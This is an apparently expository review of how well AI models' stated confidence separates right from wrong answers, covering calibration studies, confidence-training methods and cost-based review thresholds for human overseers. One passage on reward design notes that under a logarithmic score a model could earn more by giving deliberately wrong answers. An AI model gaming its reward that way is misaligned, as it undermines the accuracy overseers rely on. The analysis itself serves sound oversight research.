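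The battery sorts models into those that keep nearly all their answers, those that withdraw nearly all of them and those that withdraw selectively. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the second group, withdrew more than 90% of its answers even though it had perfect accuracy on four tasks. The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary, since moving them by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. Results also varied widely between areas. Sonnet 4.6's difference ranged from 8 points in learning to 93 points in a task on comparing magnitudes.

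Accuracy and self-monitoring were only weakly correlated across models (0.16), so the data don't support Cacioli's description of the two rankings as largely inverted. Even among the 12 models that the paper lists to illustrate the inversion, the rank correlation is only −0.19. The paper also cites Cacioli's earlier study of four open models as independent support, but the inverse link in that study did not hold when the answers were graded better. The newer paper's test battery uses fixed answer options, which makes the same grading problem less likely.

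Another claim is that discrimination changes with model size differently across model families. On the 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring, the withdrawal difference fell from 30 to 11 points as Qwen models got larger, rose from 17 to 28 points in the GPT-5.4 family, and stayed at 17 to 18 points in Google's Gemma family. These trends could be noise, because if a model gets 18 of the 90 questions wrong, its withdrawal rate for wrong answers alone has a standard error of up to 12 points.

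### Medical cases and market forecasts

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) created 45 fictional patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type disease, to cognitive problems caused by depression, or equally to both. Each case appeared in three prompt formats, which gave 108 answers that could be marked right or wrong. GPT-4.1 nano got 93.5% of them right, but its average stated confidence was only 78.4%.

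The model's AUROC was a high 0.876 and its ECE was 0.151, so it resembles an underconfident version of the sorting model. Its Brier score of 0.077 was worse than the 0.061 it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every case. Five of its seven errors came from one type of case, in which moderate signs of Alzheimer-type disease conflicted with signs of depression. In those cases it was right 44% of the time, but its average confidence was 73%. The model lowered its confidence when information was missing but not when the evidence conflicted. An overseer who knew only that the model was underconfident on average would therefore trust it too much in the cases where it failed most.

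The study also compares AUROCs for other OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | undefined |

The figures for GPT-4.1 nano differ slightly from those in the main analysis. GPT-4.1 mini made only four errors, so changing its confidence in one of them could move its AUROC by as much as 0.25. Its apparent disadvantage against the smaller nano model therefore means little. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined, but its calibration can still be measured. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so its ECE was 0.214, worse than GPT-4.1 nano's.

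In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for the probability of events traded on the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question and couldn't search for information. This tests the models' confidence about events rather than about their own answers, but it allows a full Murphy decomposition. The table shows Claude Opus's results for events before and after the end of its training data. The paper doesn't specify whether these results are for Opus 4.1 or 4.6.

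| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Brier score is better for the later events, but only because the uncertainty term is lower. Opus's advantage over always stating the base rate shrank slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022. Its forecasts separated the later events less well, as one would expect if it had learned some of the earlier outcomes in training, but they were better calibrated, which nearly made up for this. The confidence intervals overlap for both calibration and separation, so either change could be due to chance.

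### Do more accurate models discriminate better?

The evidence is mixed. Across the 15 models on ConfidenceBench, the improvement over always stating the model's accuracy as its confidence has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy. But that improvement depends on calibration as well as discrimination, and GPT-5 nano and Sonnet 4.6 did better on it than several more accurate models. The battery, which measures discrimination alone, showed almost no relationship between discrimination and accuracy. In Servajean and Servajean's experiment, GPT-5 had a clear advantage in d′ on one task but not in M-ratio.

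An older experiment is more favourable to stronger models. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible for the team. The researchers correlate this choice with whether the model had answered the same question correctly before. The correlation was generally higher for larger and newer models, but the highest was only 0.32. Models might also judge difficulty from surface features such as a question's length, so the researchers controlled for some of these.

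The experiment also measures discrimination separately from a model's general tendency to answer or delegate. xAI's Grok-3 was better than chance at choosing which questions to delegate on all four question sets, but it delegated far too often. GPT-4.1 delegated too little and was also worse at choosing.

Rankings of models agree only partly across studies. Claude models did well and Gemini models did badly both in this experiment and in the battery, which tested newer versions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, which asks for a percentage instead of a decision. Rankings can also change with the subject matter, even when models express confidence in the same form. Opus 4.6 had a far better Brier score than Opus 4.1 on ConfidenceBench (0.103 against 0.191), but a slightly worse one on later Polymarket events (0.192 against 0.183). Chance would not easily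 explain either difference.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own consistency

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how often the most common one appeared. They converted this share to the accuracy observed at that level of agreement. They then trained each model to give the most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. After training, the models state their confidence with a single answer per question.

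The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on the first three question sets together.

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), new | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
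| MetaMedQA (medicine), new | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), new | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved greatly on new questions from the subjects used in training. Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROCs don't simply reflect better answers. In new subjects, AUROC rose by only 0.04 to 0.06 on all three sets. Calibration transferred less consistently, and it got worse on TruthfulQA.

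Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version on the raw agreement shares, without converting them to observed accuracy. On the three training subjects, its AUROC was about the same (0.69 to 0.87), but its ECE was much higher (0.25 to 0.40). The model thus learned discrimination from its own consistency, but it needed answers marked right or wrong to become well calibrated.

The researchers also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve their stated confidence on single questions, and training on single questions didn't reliably improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks together gave better results in the new subjects than training on single questions alone, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 and ECEs of 0.13 to 0.15. For Llama, the combined training improved stated confidence but made the comparisons worse.

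### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each right answer and so makes similar answers more likely. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one takes no account of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from it:

reward = y − (c − y)²

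If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The best confidence is therefore c = p, which gives a reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, by contrast, an honest model would expect a reward of −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and has a stated confidence of 0%, so it could get a higher reward by giving deliberately wrong answers.

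Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some paragraphs so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
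| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Rewarding only correctness lowers the model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 and makes it more accurate, but its confidence becomes useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. Its ECE also equals its error rate of 37%. The model would get the same AUROC and ECE by stating 100% confidence every time.

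Adding the Brier score improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Almost all of the improvement in discrimination carried over to other question sets, but much of the improvement in calibration did not. The result on TruthfulQA in the fine-tuning study was similar. One explanation is that a mapping from evidence to probability learned on questions of one difficulty doesn't fit questions of another.

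Even after training, a model's stated confidence also may not reflect all the information in its activations. On the HotpotQA questions, the average token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC (0.72) than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier score, although its ECE was 0.36. Sarfati and colleagues applied a related training method to the newer Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition mathematics. A probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best other signal. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), so the better signal depended on whether one needed discrimination or calibration.

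### Habits that training preserves

Reasoning models tend to state their confidence as one of a few high values, and this can make reinforcement learning less effective. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, whether or not the answers were right.

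Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. For each possible confidence value, the strength of the training signal is

how often the model states the value × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 95% confidence in 999 of 1,000 cases and 30% in the remaining one, the signal in favour of 30% is about 0.0004. If it states the two values equally often, the signal is about 0.106, which is about 250 times as strong.

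To get around this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. The average target is still 30%, but the model also learns to give right answers higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics.

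| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reward with Brier score | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward with Brier score | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

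Fine-tuning alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination outside mathematics, where ECE nearly halved and AUROC fell. Another reward method, C3RL, had a similar effect within mathematics, reducing ECE from 0.344 to 0.281 and AUROC from 0.719 to 0.684. Judged by ECE alone, both results would count as improvements.

Wang and colleagues report results that seem to conflict on what the Brier reward does by itself. They write that ECE falls during this training but AUROC does not rise, which they attribute to the model switching between a few frequently used values. Yet in their final results, AUROC is 0.824 after this training and 0.719 without it. The two comparisons may use different questions or starting points. The final results are consistent with the large gain in discrimination that Damani and colleagues found, so the safer conclusion is that relying on a few values limits the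 gain but does not prevent it.

### Improving confidence without retraining

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a model a record of its past performance without changing the model itself. After the model states its confidence in a task, the system finds 50 similar earlier tasks for which the stated confidence was also similar, and calculates how often the model succeeded. It then shows the model some of this history and asks for a new estimate. The final confidence is the average of the success rate and the new estimate.

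This can improve discrimination in a way that ordinary recalibration can't, because the record might lower a 90% to 60% for one kind of task and raise it to 95% for another. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing which kinds of task are hard, and that knowledge helps less when all the tasks are of one kind.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks with four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 23 of 24 comparisons, its AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples, and its ECE was much lower. It needed only one answer per question. On agent tasks, rejecting the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. A record from another model usually worked nearly as well, but it failed where the two models made different mistakes.

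## Which property matters more for an oversight decision?

Which property matters more depends on how the overseer uses the confidence signal. If the overseer reviews a fixed number of answers, usually only the ranking of the answers by confidence matters. If the overseer reviews every answer below some confidence value, the signal must also be calibrated near that value. Predicting how many errors will get through requires only that average confidence matches accuracy.

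Suppose that in the running example, a review costs 3, a missed error costs 20, and reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. Each model gives 1,000 answers and makes 200 errors, so reviewing every answer costs 3,000 and reviewing none costs 4,000.

### A fixed number of reviews

An overseer with time for 400 reviews should spend them on the answers most likely to be wrong. As in the first section, this leaves about 120 of the constant model's errors undetected but only 12 of the sorting model's. With the constant model, the cost is

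400 × 3 + 120 × 20 = 3,600.

With the sorting model, it is

400 × 3 + 12 × 20 = 1,440.

Recalibration changes neither figure, because the same 400 answers have the lowest confidence whether their label is 90% or 53%.

This assumes that all the answers come from one model. Suppose the overseer instead puts both models' answers in a single queue. The constant model's 80% is lower than either of the sorting model's values, so the overseer uses all 400 reviews on the constant model's answers and finds about 80 errors. After recalibration, the overseer uses them on the sorting model's weaker group and finds 188.

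Calibration also matters if some errors do more damage than others. The overseer should then rank answers by expected damage, which is the chance of an error times the harm it would do. Suppose the sorting model gives 90% confidence to an answer where an error would do 20 units of harm, and 99% to one where it would do 300. If those confidence levels were accurate, the expected damage would be 2 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the second would be more urgent. But the model's real error rates at those levels are 47% and 2%, which makes the expected damage 9.4 and 6, so the first answer is more urgent.

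### A fixed confidence threshold

Many systems instead send an answer to a person whenever its confidence is too low. The best threshold follows from the costs. Let r be the cost of a review, L the cost of a missed error and p the chance that the answer is right. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p)L on average, and reviewing it costs r. A review is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − p)L > r, or p < 1 − r/L.

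Here the threshold is 1 − 3/20 = 85%. If reviewers caught only a share d of the errors, a review would prevent less damage, and the threshold would be 1 − r/(dL). If they caught three quarters of the errors, it would be 80%.

The rule refers to the true chance p, but the overseer sees only the model's confidence. Applying the 85% threshold to that confidence gives these results:

| Model | Answers reviewed | Errors missed | Cost |
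|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Sorting, as stated | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Sorting, recalibrated | 400 | 12 | 1,440 |

The constant model's confidence never varies, so the overseer has to review either everything or nothing. Both of the sorting model's stated values are above the 85% threshold, so the overseer reviews nothing and every error gets through, which is worse than ignoring the confidence and reviewing everything. Recalibration moves the weaker group's confidence below the threshold and brings the cost to less than half of the constant model's.

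Only calibration near the threshold matters. If the sorting model stated 84% instead of 90% for its weaker group, it would still be overconfident there by 31 points, but the overseer would review that group and the total cost would fall to 1,440. If a missed error cost 200, the threshold would rise to 98.5%, and the overseer would review the weaker group even at its stated 90%. The large miscalibration there would then do no harm, but the overseer would wrongly accept the 600 answers given with 99% confidence, which are right only 98% of the time. The total cost would be 3,600, compared with 3,000 after recalibration, when the overseer would review everything.

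Weather forecasts show the same effect. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) studied thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia. Meteorologists regularly capped the probabilities at just under 30% to match a separate outlook that used broad categories. Their edited forecasts were better than the automated ones for users whose threshold for taking precautions was between 30% and 53%, but worse for those whose threshold was between 22% and 29%.

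Loveday and colleagues also simulated forecasts to show that calibration can matter more than discrimination at a particular threshold. One forecaster halved the true probabilities and another doubled them, so both still ranked all the cases perfectly. A third added random noise to the true probabilities, which worsened the ranking but kept the forecasts roughly calibrated. For users with a threshold of about 20%, the noisy forecasts were the best of the three.

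Poor calibration is a practical problem for confidence thresholds. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured how confident models were when filling gaps in proofs about equations. Overconfidence was so common that they consider simple thresholds unreliable.

An overseer could instead keep the stated values and look for the threshold that would have given the lowest cost on past answers. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes such a method for weather forecasts, and the method removes the need to calibrate them. In the running example, any threshold between 90% and 99% would reduce the sorting model's cost to 1,440. But like recalibration, this search needs labelled answers, and the overseer has to repeat it whenever the costs change.

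### Predicting errors and deciding whether to deploy

The expected number of errors is the sum of 1 − c over all the answers. For the constant model this gives 200, which is correct. For the sorting model it gives

600 × 0.01 + 400 × 0.10 = 46,

less than a quarter of the real number. Discrimination doesn't help with this prediction, and neither does calibration at each separate level, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the sum. The experiment with open conjectures in the first section shows how far off such a prediction can be.

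A similar calculation can help a company decide whether to deploy a model. Suppose each answer saves the company 2, for a total of 2,000, and nobody will review the answers. The sorting model's confidence implies damage of 46 × 20 = 920, so deployment looks profitable, but the real damage would be 4,000. The constant model would cause the same damage, but the company could tell from the model's confidence beforehand that deployment would lose money.

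If the company can review some of the answers, discrimination matters again. With 400 reviews, the sorting model's total cost is 1,440, so deploying it is worthwhile. The constant model isn't worth deploying no matter how many answers the company reviews, because its cost never falls below 3,000.

Average confidence is useful mainly when there are no labels for the questions the model will face. A company that can label a random sample of those answers can estimate the model's accuracy directly.

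### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have used the same reasoning since the early twentieth century. In their cost-loss model, a user can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather or risk a loss L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, state that the user should take precautions if the forecast probability exceeds C/L. In AI oversight, a wrong answer corresponds to the bad weather and a review to the protection. Here C/L is 3/20, so the threshold is a 15% chance of error, which is equivalent to 85% confidence.

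Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures how much a forecast is worth to a particular user. The scale runs from 0, for the better of always or never taking precautions, to 1, for perfect forecasts. In the running example, the better blanket policy costs 3,000. A perfect signal would lead the overseer to review exactly the 200 wrong answers, at a cost of 600. The recalibrated sorting model is therefore worth

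(3,000 − 1,440) / (3,000 − 600) = 0.65.

The constant model is worth 0, and the sorting model as stated is worth −0.42.

The same forecasts can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. Richardson evaluated forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions. Their Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over always stating the base rate, was only 0.06, but their ROC-area skill score was 0.65. The Brier skill score equals the overall value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most of these users gain little from forecasts of a rare event. The ROC score is close to the value for the users who benefit most, which was about 0.6 here.

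Cost-loss ratios tend to be low in practice. Richardson gives estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If the cost of reviewing an AI answer is similarly low relative to the loss from a missed error, the relevant confidence thresholds lie between about 87% and 99%. The Brier score gives this range no more weight than any other range of the same width, so two models with the same Brier score can perform very differently within it.

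The Murphy curve, which plots a model's average penalty at each threshold, avoids this problem. Dimitriadis and colleagues interpret its height as the loss to a decision maker with that threshold. At 85%, the heights are 0.24 for the constant model, 0.34 for the sorting model and 0.084 for the recalibrated one. The costs in the table above are these heights multiplied by 10 (half the cost of a missed error) and by 1,000 answers, plus the 600 that perfect oversight would cost.

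### When the costs are not yet known

An evaluator often has to compare models before knowing what errors and reviews will cost. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, work out the expected loss for classifiers in general if every cost ratio is equally likely. The right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold once the costs are known. In terms of oversight, their main results are:

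| How the overseer decides what to review | Measure that determines the expected loss |
|---|---|
| Uses the same threshold whatever the costs | Misclassification rate at that threshold |
| Uses the confidence threshold implied by the costs | Brier score |
| Reviews a share of the answers set by the costs | AUROC |
| Uses the best possible threshold for the costs | Brier score after ideal recalibration |

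In the third method, the overseer ignores the confidence values and uses only their order. If the costs imply a threshold of 85%, the overseer reviews the least confident 85% of the answers. With base rate b, the expected loss is

1/3 − b(1 − b)(2 × AUROC − 1).

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classifiers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
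| Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with a fixed threshold of 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Loss with thresholds on the stated probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Loss with a share set by the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A is worse if users rely on its probabilities as stated, but it has the lowest loss in the table if they use only its ranking. Neither AUROC nor the Brier score is therefore enough on its own to identify the best combination of model and method.

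However, a ranking doesn't show where to stop reviewing. The third method reviews a share of answers that depends on the costs and not on how many answers are wrong, so its expected loss is 1/12 even when the ranking is perfect and half the answers are wrong. For the sorting model, this method has an expected loss of 0.225 if ties are broken at random. The expected loss is 0.166 with thresholds on the stated confidence and 0.111 after recalibration. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that for a perfectly calibrated model, the threshold implied by the costs is the best possible.

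### Accuracy and coverage

In selective prediction, a system gives its more confident answers and withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of answers it gives. An accuracy–coverage curve plots the accuracy of those answers at each level of coverage, and a risk–coverage curve plots their error rate. Both curves depend only on how the system's confidence ranks its answers.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the curve with that of a perfect ranking. If a model's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy until coverage reaches a. Beyond that point, the system has to include wrong answers, and accuracy is a divided by coverage. For the running example, the values are:

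| Coverage | Constant model | Sorting model | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap below the perfect curve to five sources: unpredictable cases, limits of the model, ranking errors, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order has little effect on the gap, because it doesn't fix ranking errors.

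The area under an accuracy–coverage curve summarises the curve in one number, but it favours models that are accurate at full coverage. One remedy is to measure the area between the model's curve and a perfect curve. Another is to multiply accuracy by coverage, which gives less weight to low-coverage results based on only a few answers. AUROC avoids the bias towards accurate models, but it can rank models differently from the area under the accuracy–coverage curve.

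Cacioli measured how much withholding answers improves the accuracy of small open models on trivia questions. The table shows the accuracy of all answers and of the half with the highest token probabilities. The last column gives the improvement as a share of what a perfect ranking would achieve.

| Model | All answers | Most confident half | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
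| Llama 3, base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 55% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 47% |

Gemma 2 is the most accurate when it answers every question, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 is more accurate when both answer only half of the questions. An overseer who plans to use selective prediction should therefore compare the models' accuracy at the intended coverage.

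Cacioli reports that the gains of all four models follow the same order as their normalised meta-I. (A remark in the paper that Mistral gains most contradicts this and seems to be left over from an earlier version.) A close match is unsurprising because both measures come from the same answers and the same signal. Cacioli also argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because each gain compares a model with itself, but a less accurate model has more room to improve. If each gain is measured as a share of the gain possible for that model, the two Llama models swap places and Gemma 2 remains last.

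### Is calibration cheap to repair?

For systems that act on confidence, Cacioli recommends choosing a more informative confidence signal over a lower ECE. The usual argument is that a developer can correct miscalibration afterwards but can't recover information that the signal lacks.

Even a crude correction to a model's confidence values can be enough for a good oversight decision. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence value by the same number, T. The developer chooses the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled answers. For the sorting model, the best T is about 2, which changes 99% to 91% and 90% to 75%. These values are still wrong by 7 and 22 percentage points, but they fall on the correct sides of the 85% threshold, so the cost drops from 4,000 to 1,440.

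Recalibrating a model for a new setting may take few labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from the new setting were enough to recover most of the calibration. The method works because a model's ranking often carries over to new data better than its confidence values do.

High thresholds are harder to get right, so repair takes the most labelled data where missed errors do the most harm. With 20 labelled answers from the sorting model's weaker group, which is 53% accurate, there is only about a 0.3% chance that 17 or more will be right and hide the need for review. But telling 98% accuracy from 99% takes about 800 labelled answers at that confidence level just to bring the standard error down to half a percentage point.

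The labels also have to cover the answers the overseer accepts without review. An overseer who reviews only low-confidence answers never learns how accurate the others are. The random reviews that *AI Assurance* recommends would supply those labels.

A correction can also fail when the questions change. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 models that judged whether other models' answers were correct. The answers covered eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another, for 1,176 transfers. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, did harm in 34% of cases when fitted in a different area. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new area did harm in 9%. The judges were mostly small open models, and each test used only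 24 answers, so individual results are noisy.

Changes in accuracy poorly predicted whether a correction would fail. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Overall accuracy can stay the same while calibration gets worse. Suppose a calibrated model gives 75% confidence to half of its answers and 25% to the rest. If the two groups swap accuracies on new questions, overall accuracy stays at 50%, but the average calibration error rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

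Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on new questions using only old labels and unlabelled new answers. Two situations can look identical without new labels but need different corrections, and any method will be off by at least 25 points in one of them.

Other recent results show partial transfer:

- *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests a correction for a model called Laya after changes to the input text. Putting the text in capitals raised Laya's ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on normal text lowered it to 0.169, and one fitted on the changed text lowered it to 0.116. The old correction thus achieved 63% of the possible improvement. For a fine-tuned model, Maya-v1, the corresponding figures imply only 38%.
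- In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one calibration method had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics questions. Another version was more robust. When the language of the questions changed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.
- *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state better confidence before and after reasoning. The training also improved calibration on other subjects, but some miscalibration remained.

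Discrimination can also fail on new questions, and recalibration can't fix that. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tests signals including token probabilities, agreement among samples and stated confidence. On much harder biomedical questions, their AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level. Even perfect recalibration would only have made the signals behave much like the constant model, which gives every question the same confidence.

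The argument for putting discrimination first is sound when the overseer can keep labelling a random sample of current answers. Without such labels, applying a fixed threshold to a miscalibrated signal may be no safer than applying one to an uninformative signal.

### What a good AUROC can hide

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no overseer would use. Another invented model also gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. It gives high confidence to 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and low confidence to 40 right answers and 160 wrong ones.

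| | Sorting model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Errors missed after 200 reviews | 106 | 40 |
| Errors missed after 400 reviews | 12 | 30 |

The new model has the higher AUROC and is much better for an overseer who can make only 200 reviews. But an overseer who can make 400 reviews would miss 2.5 times as many errors with the new model as with the other one, because more of the new model's errors have high confidence.

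The statistician David Hand raised a more general objection in 2009. If users choose the best threshold for their costs, AUROC corresponds to an average over cost ratios whose weights depend on the model, so different models are in effect judged by different standards. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defend the measure in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They later explained that expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises if the user picks at random what share of answers to accept. This answers Hand's charge of incoherence, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concede that users will hardly ever know so little about their costs.

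A partial area measures only the relevant part of the ROC curve. For example, an overseer who is willing to accept at most 10% of the wrong answers can take the area between false-alarm rates of 0 and 10% and divide it by 0.1. The result is the average share of right answers accepted within that range. It is 0.52 for the sorting model and 0.24 for the new one, the reverse of their order by AUROC. The evaluator should choose the range before seeing the results. Partial areas are noisier than the full area because they depend on fewer wrong answers, in this example only about 20 of the 200.

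A risk–coverage curve gives similar information and may be easier to use. At 80% coverage, 13% of the sorting model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the new model's. At 60% coverage, the figures are 2% and 5%.

None of these measures shows how serious the errors are. Suppose one of the 12 errors that the sorting model makes with 99% confidence would cost 2,000 instead of 20. With 400 reviews, the total cost would be

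400 × 3 + 11 × 20 + 2,000 = 3,420,

which is more than the cost of reviewing everything, although the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve haven't changed. If the overseer could tell in advance which answers had such high stakes, the threshold for them would be 1 − 3/2,000 = 99.85%. Very few evaluations have enough data to check calibration at that level, so reviewing all such answers would be safer.

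The threshold rule also minimises only the average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes about once in 30 days, where protection costs a tenth of the possible loss. Average losses over a month are lowest when the warning system has a false-alarm rate of 8%, at which it catches about 48% of the events. Limiting losses in unusually bad months requires a false-alarm rate of 23%, at which it catches about 75%. An overseer who cannot tolerate a run of missed errors should likewise review more answers than the rule requires.

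## Does it matter which property people see?

Often a person reads an AI's answer and its confidence score, then accepts the answer or keeps their own, without an automatic threshold deciding for them. Poor calibration then does harm only if the person believes the number, and they benefit from good discrimination only if they use it.

### A model of the choice

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, model this choice with signal detection theory. The AI is right with probability θ. The log-odds of its confidence follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ when it is right and another with mean μ₀ when it is wrong. Both curves have the standard deviation σ, and the separation between them is

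d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ.

This separation measures discrimination, and it corresponds to a type 2 AUROC of Φ(d/√2).

In the simplest version, the person has the same chance h of being right on every question. The higher the AI's confidence, the more likely its answer is to be right, and at some level that chance equals h. Li and Steyvers call this level the switch-point. The person does best by accepting the AI's answer above it and keeping their own below it. With logit(p) for the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)], the switch-point c* is given by

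logit(c*) = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + σ² × [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / (μ₁ − μ₀).

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the switch-point lies halfway between the two curves. A more accurate person should require higher confidence from the AI before deferring to it.

The accuracy of the final answers is then

joint accuracy = h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2. The first square bracket is the share of questions on which the person keeps their own answer. The last term is the share on which the person accepts a right answer from the AI.

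Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, and so is the AI, with a separation of 1.5 (an AUROC of 0.86). Then r is −0.75, and joint accuracy is

0.7 × [0.7 × 0.227 + 0.3 × 0.773] + 0.7 × 0.773 = 0.815.

The person keeps their own answer on 39% of the questions. The AI is right on only 41% of those, while the person is right on 70%, and this difference accounts for the whole gain.

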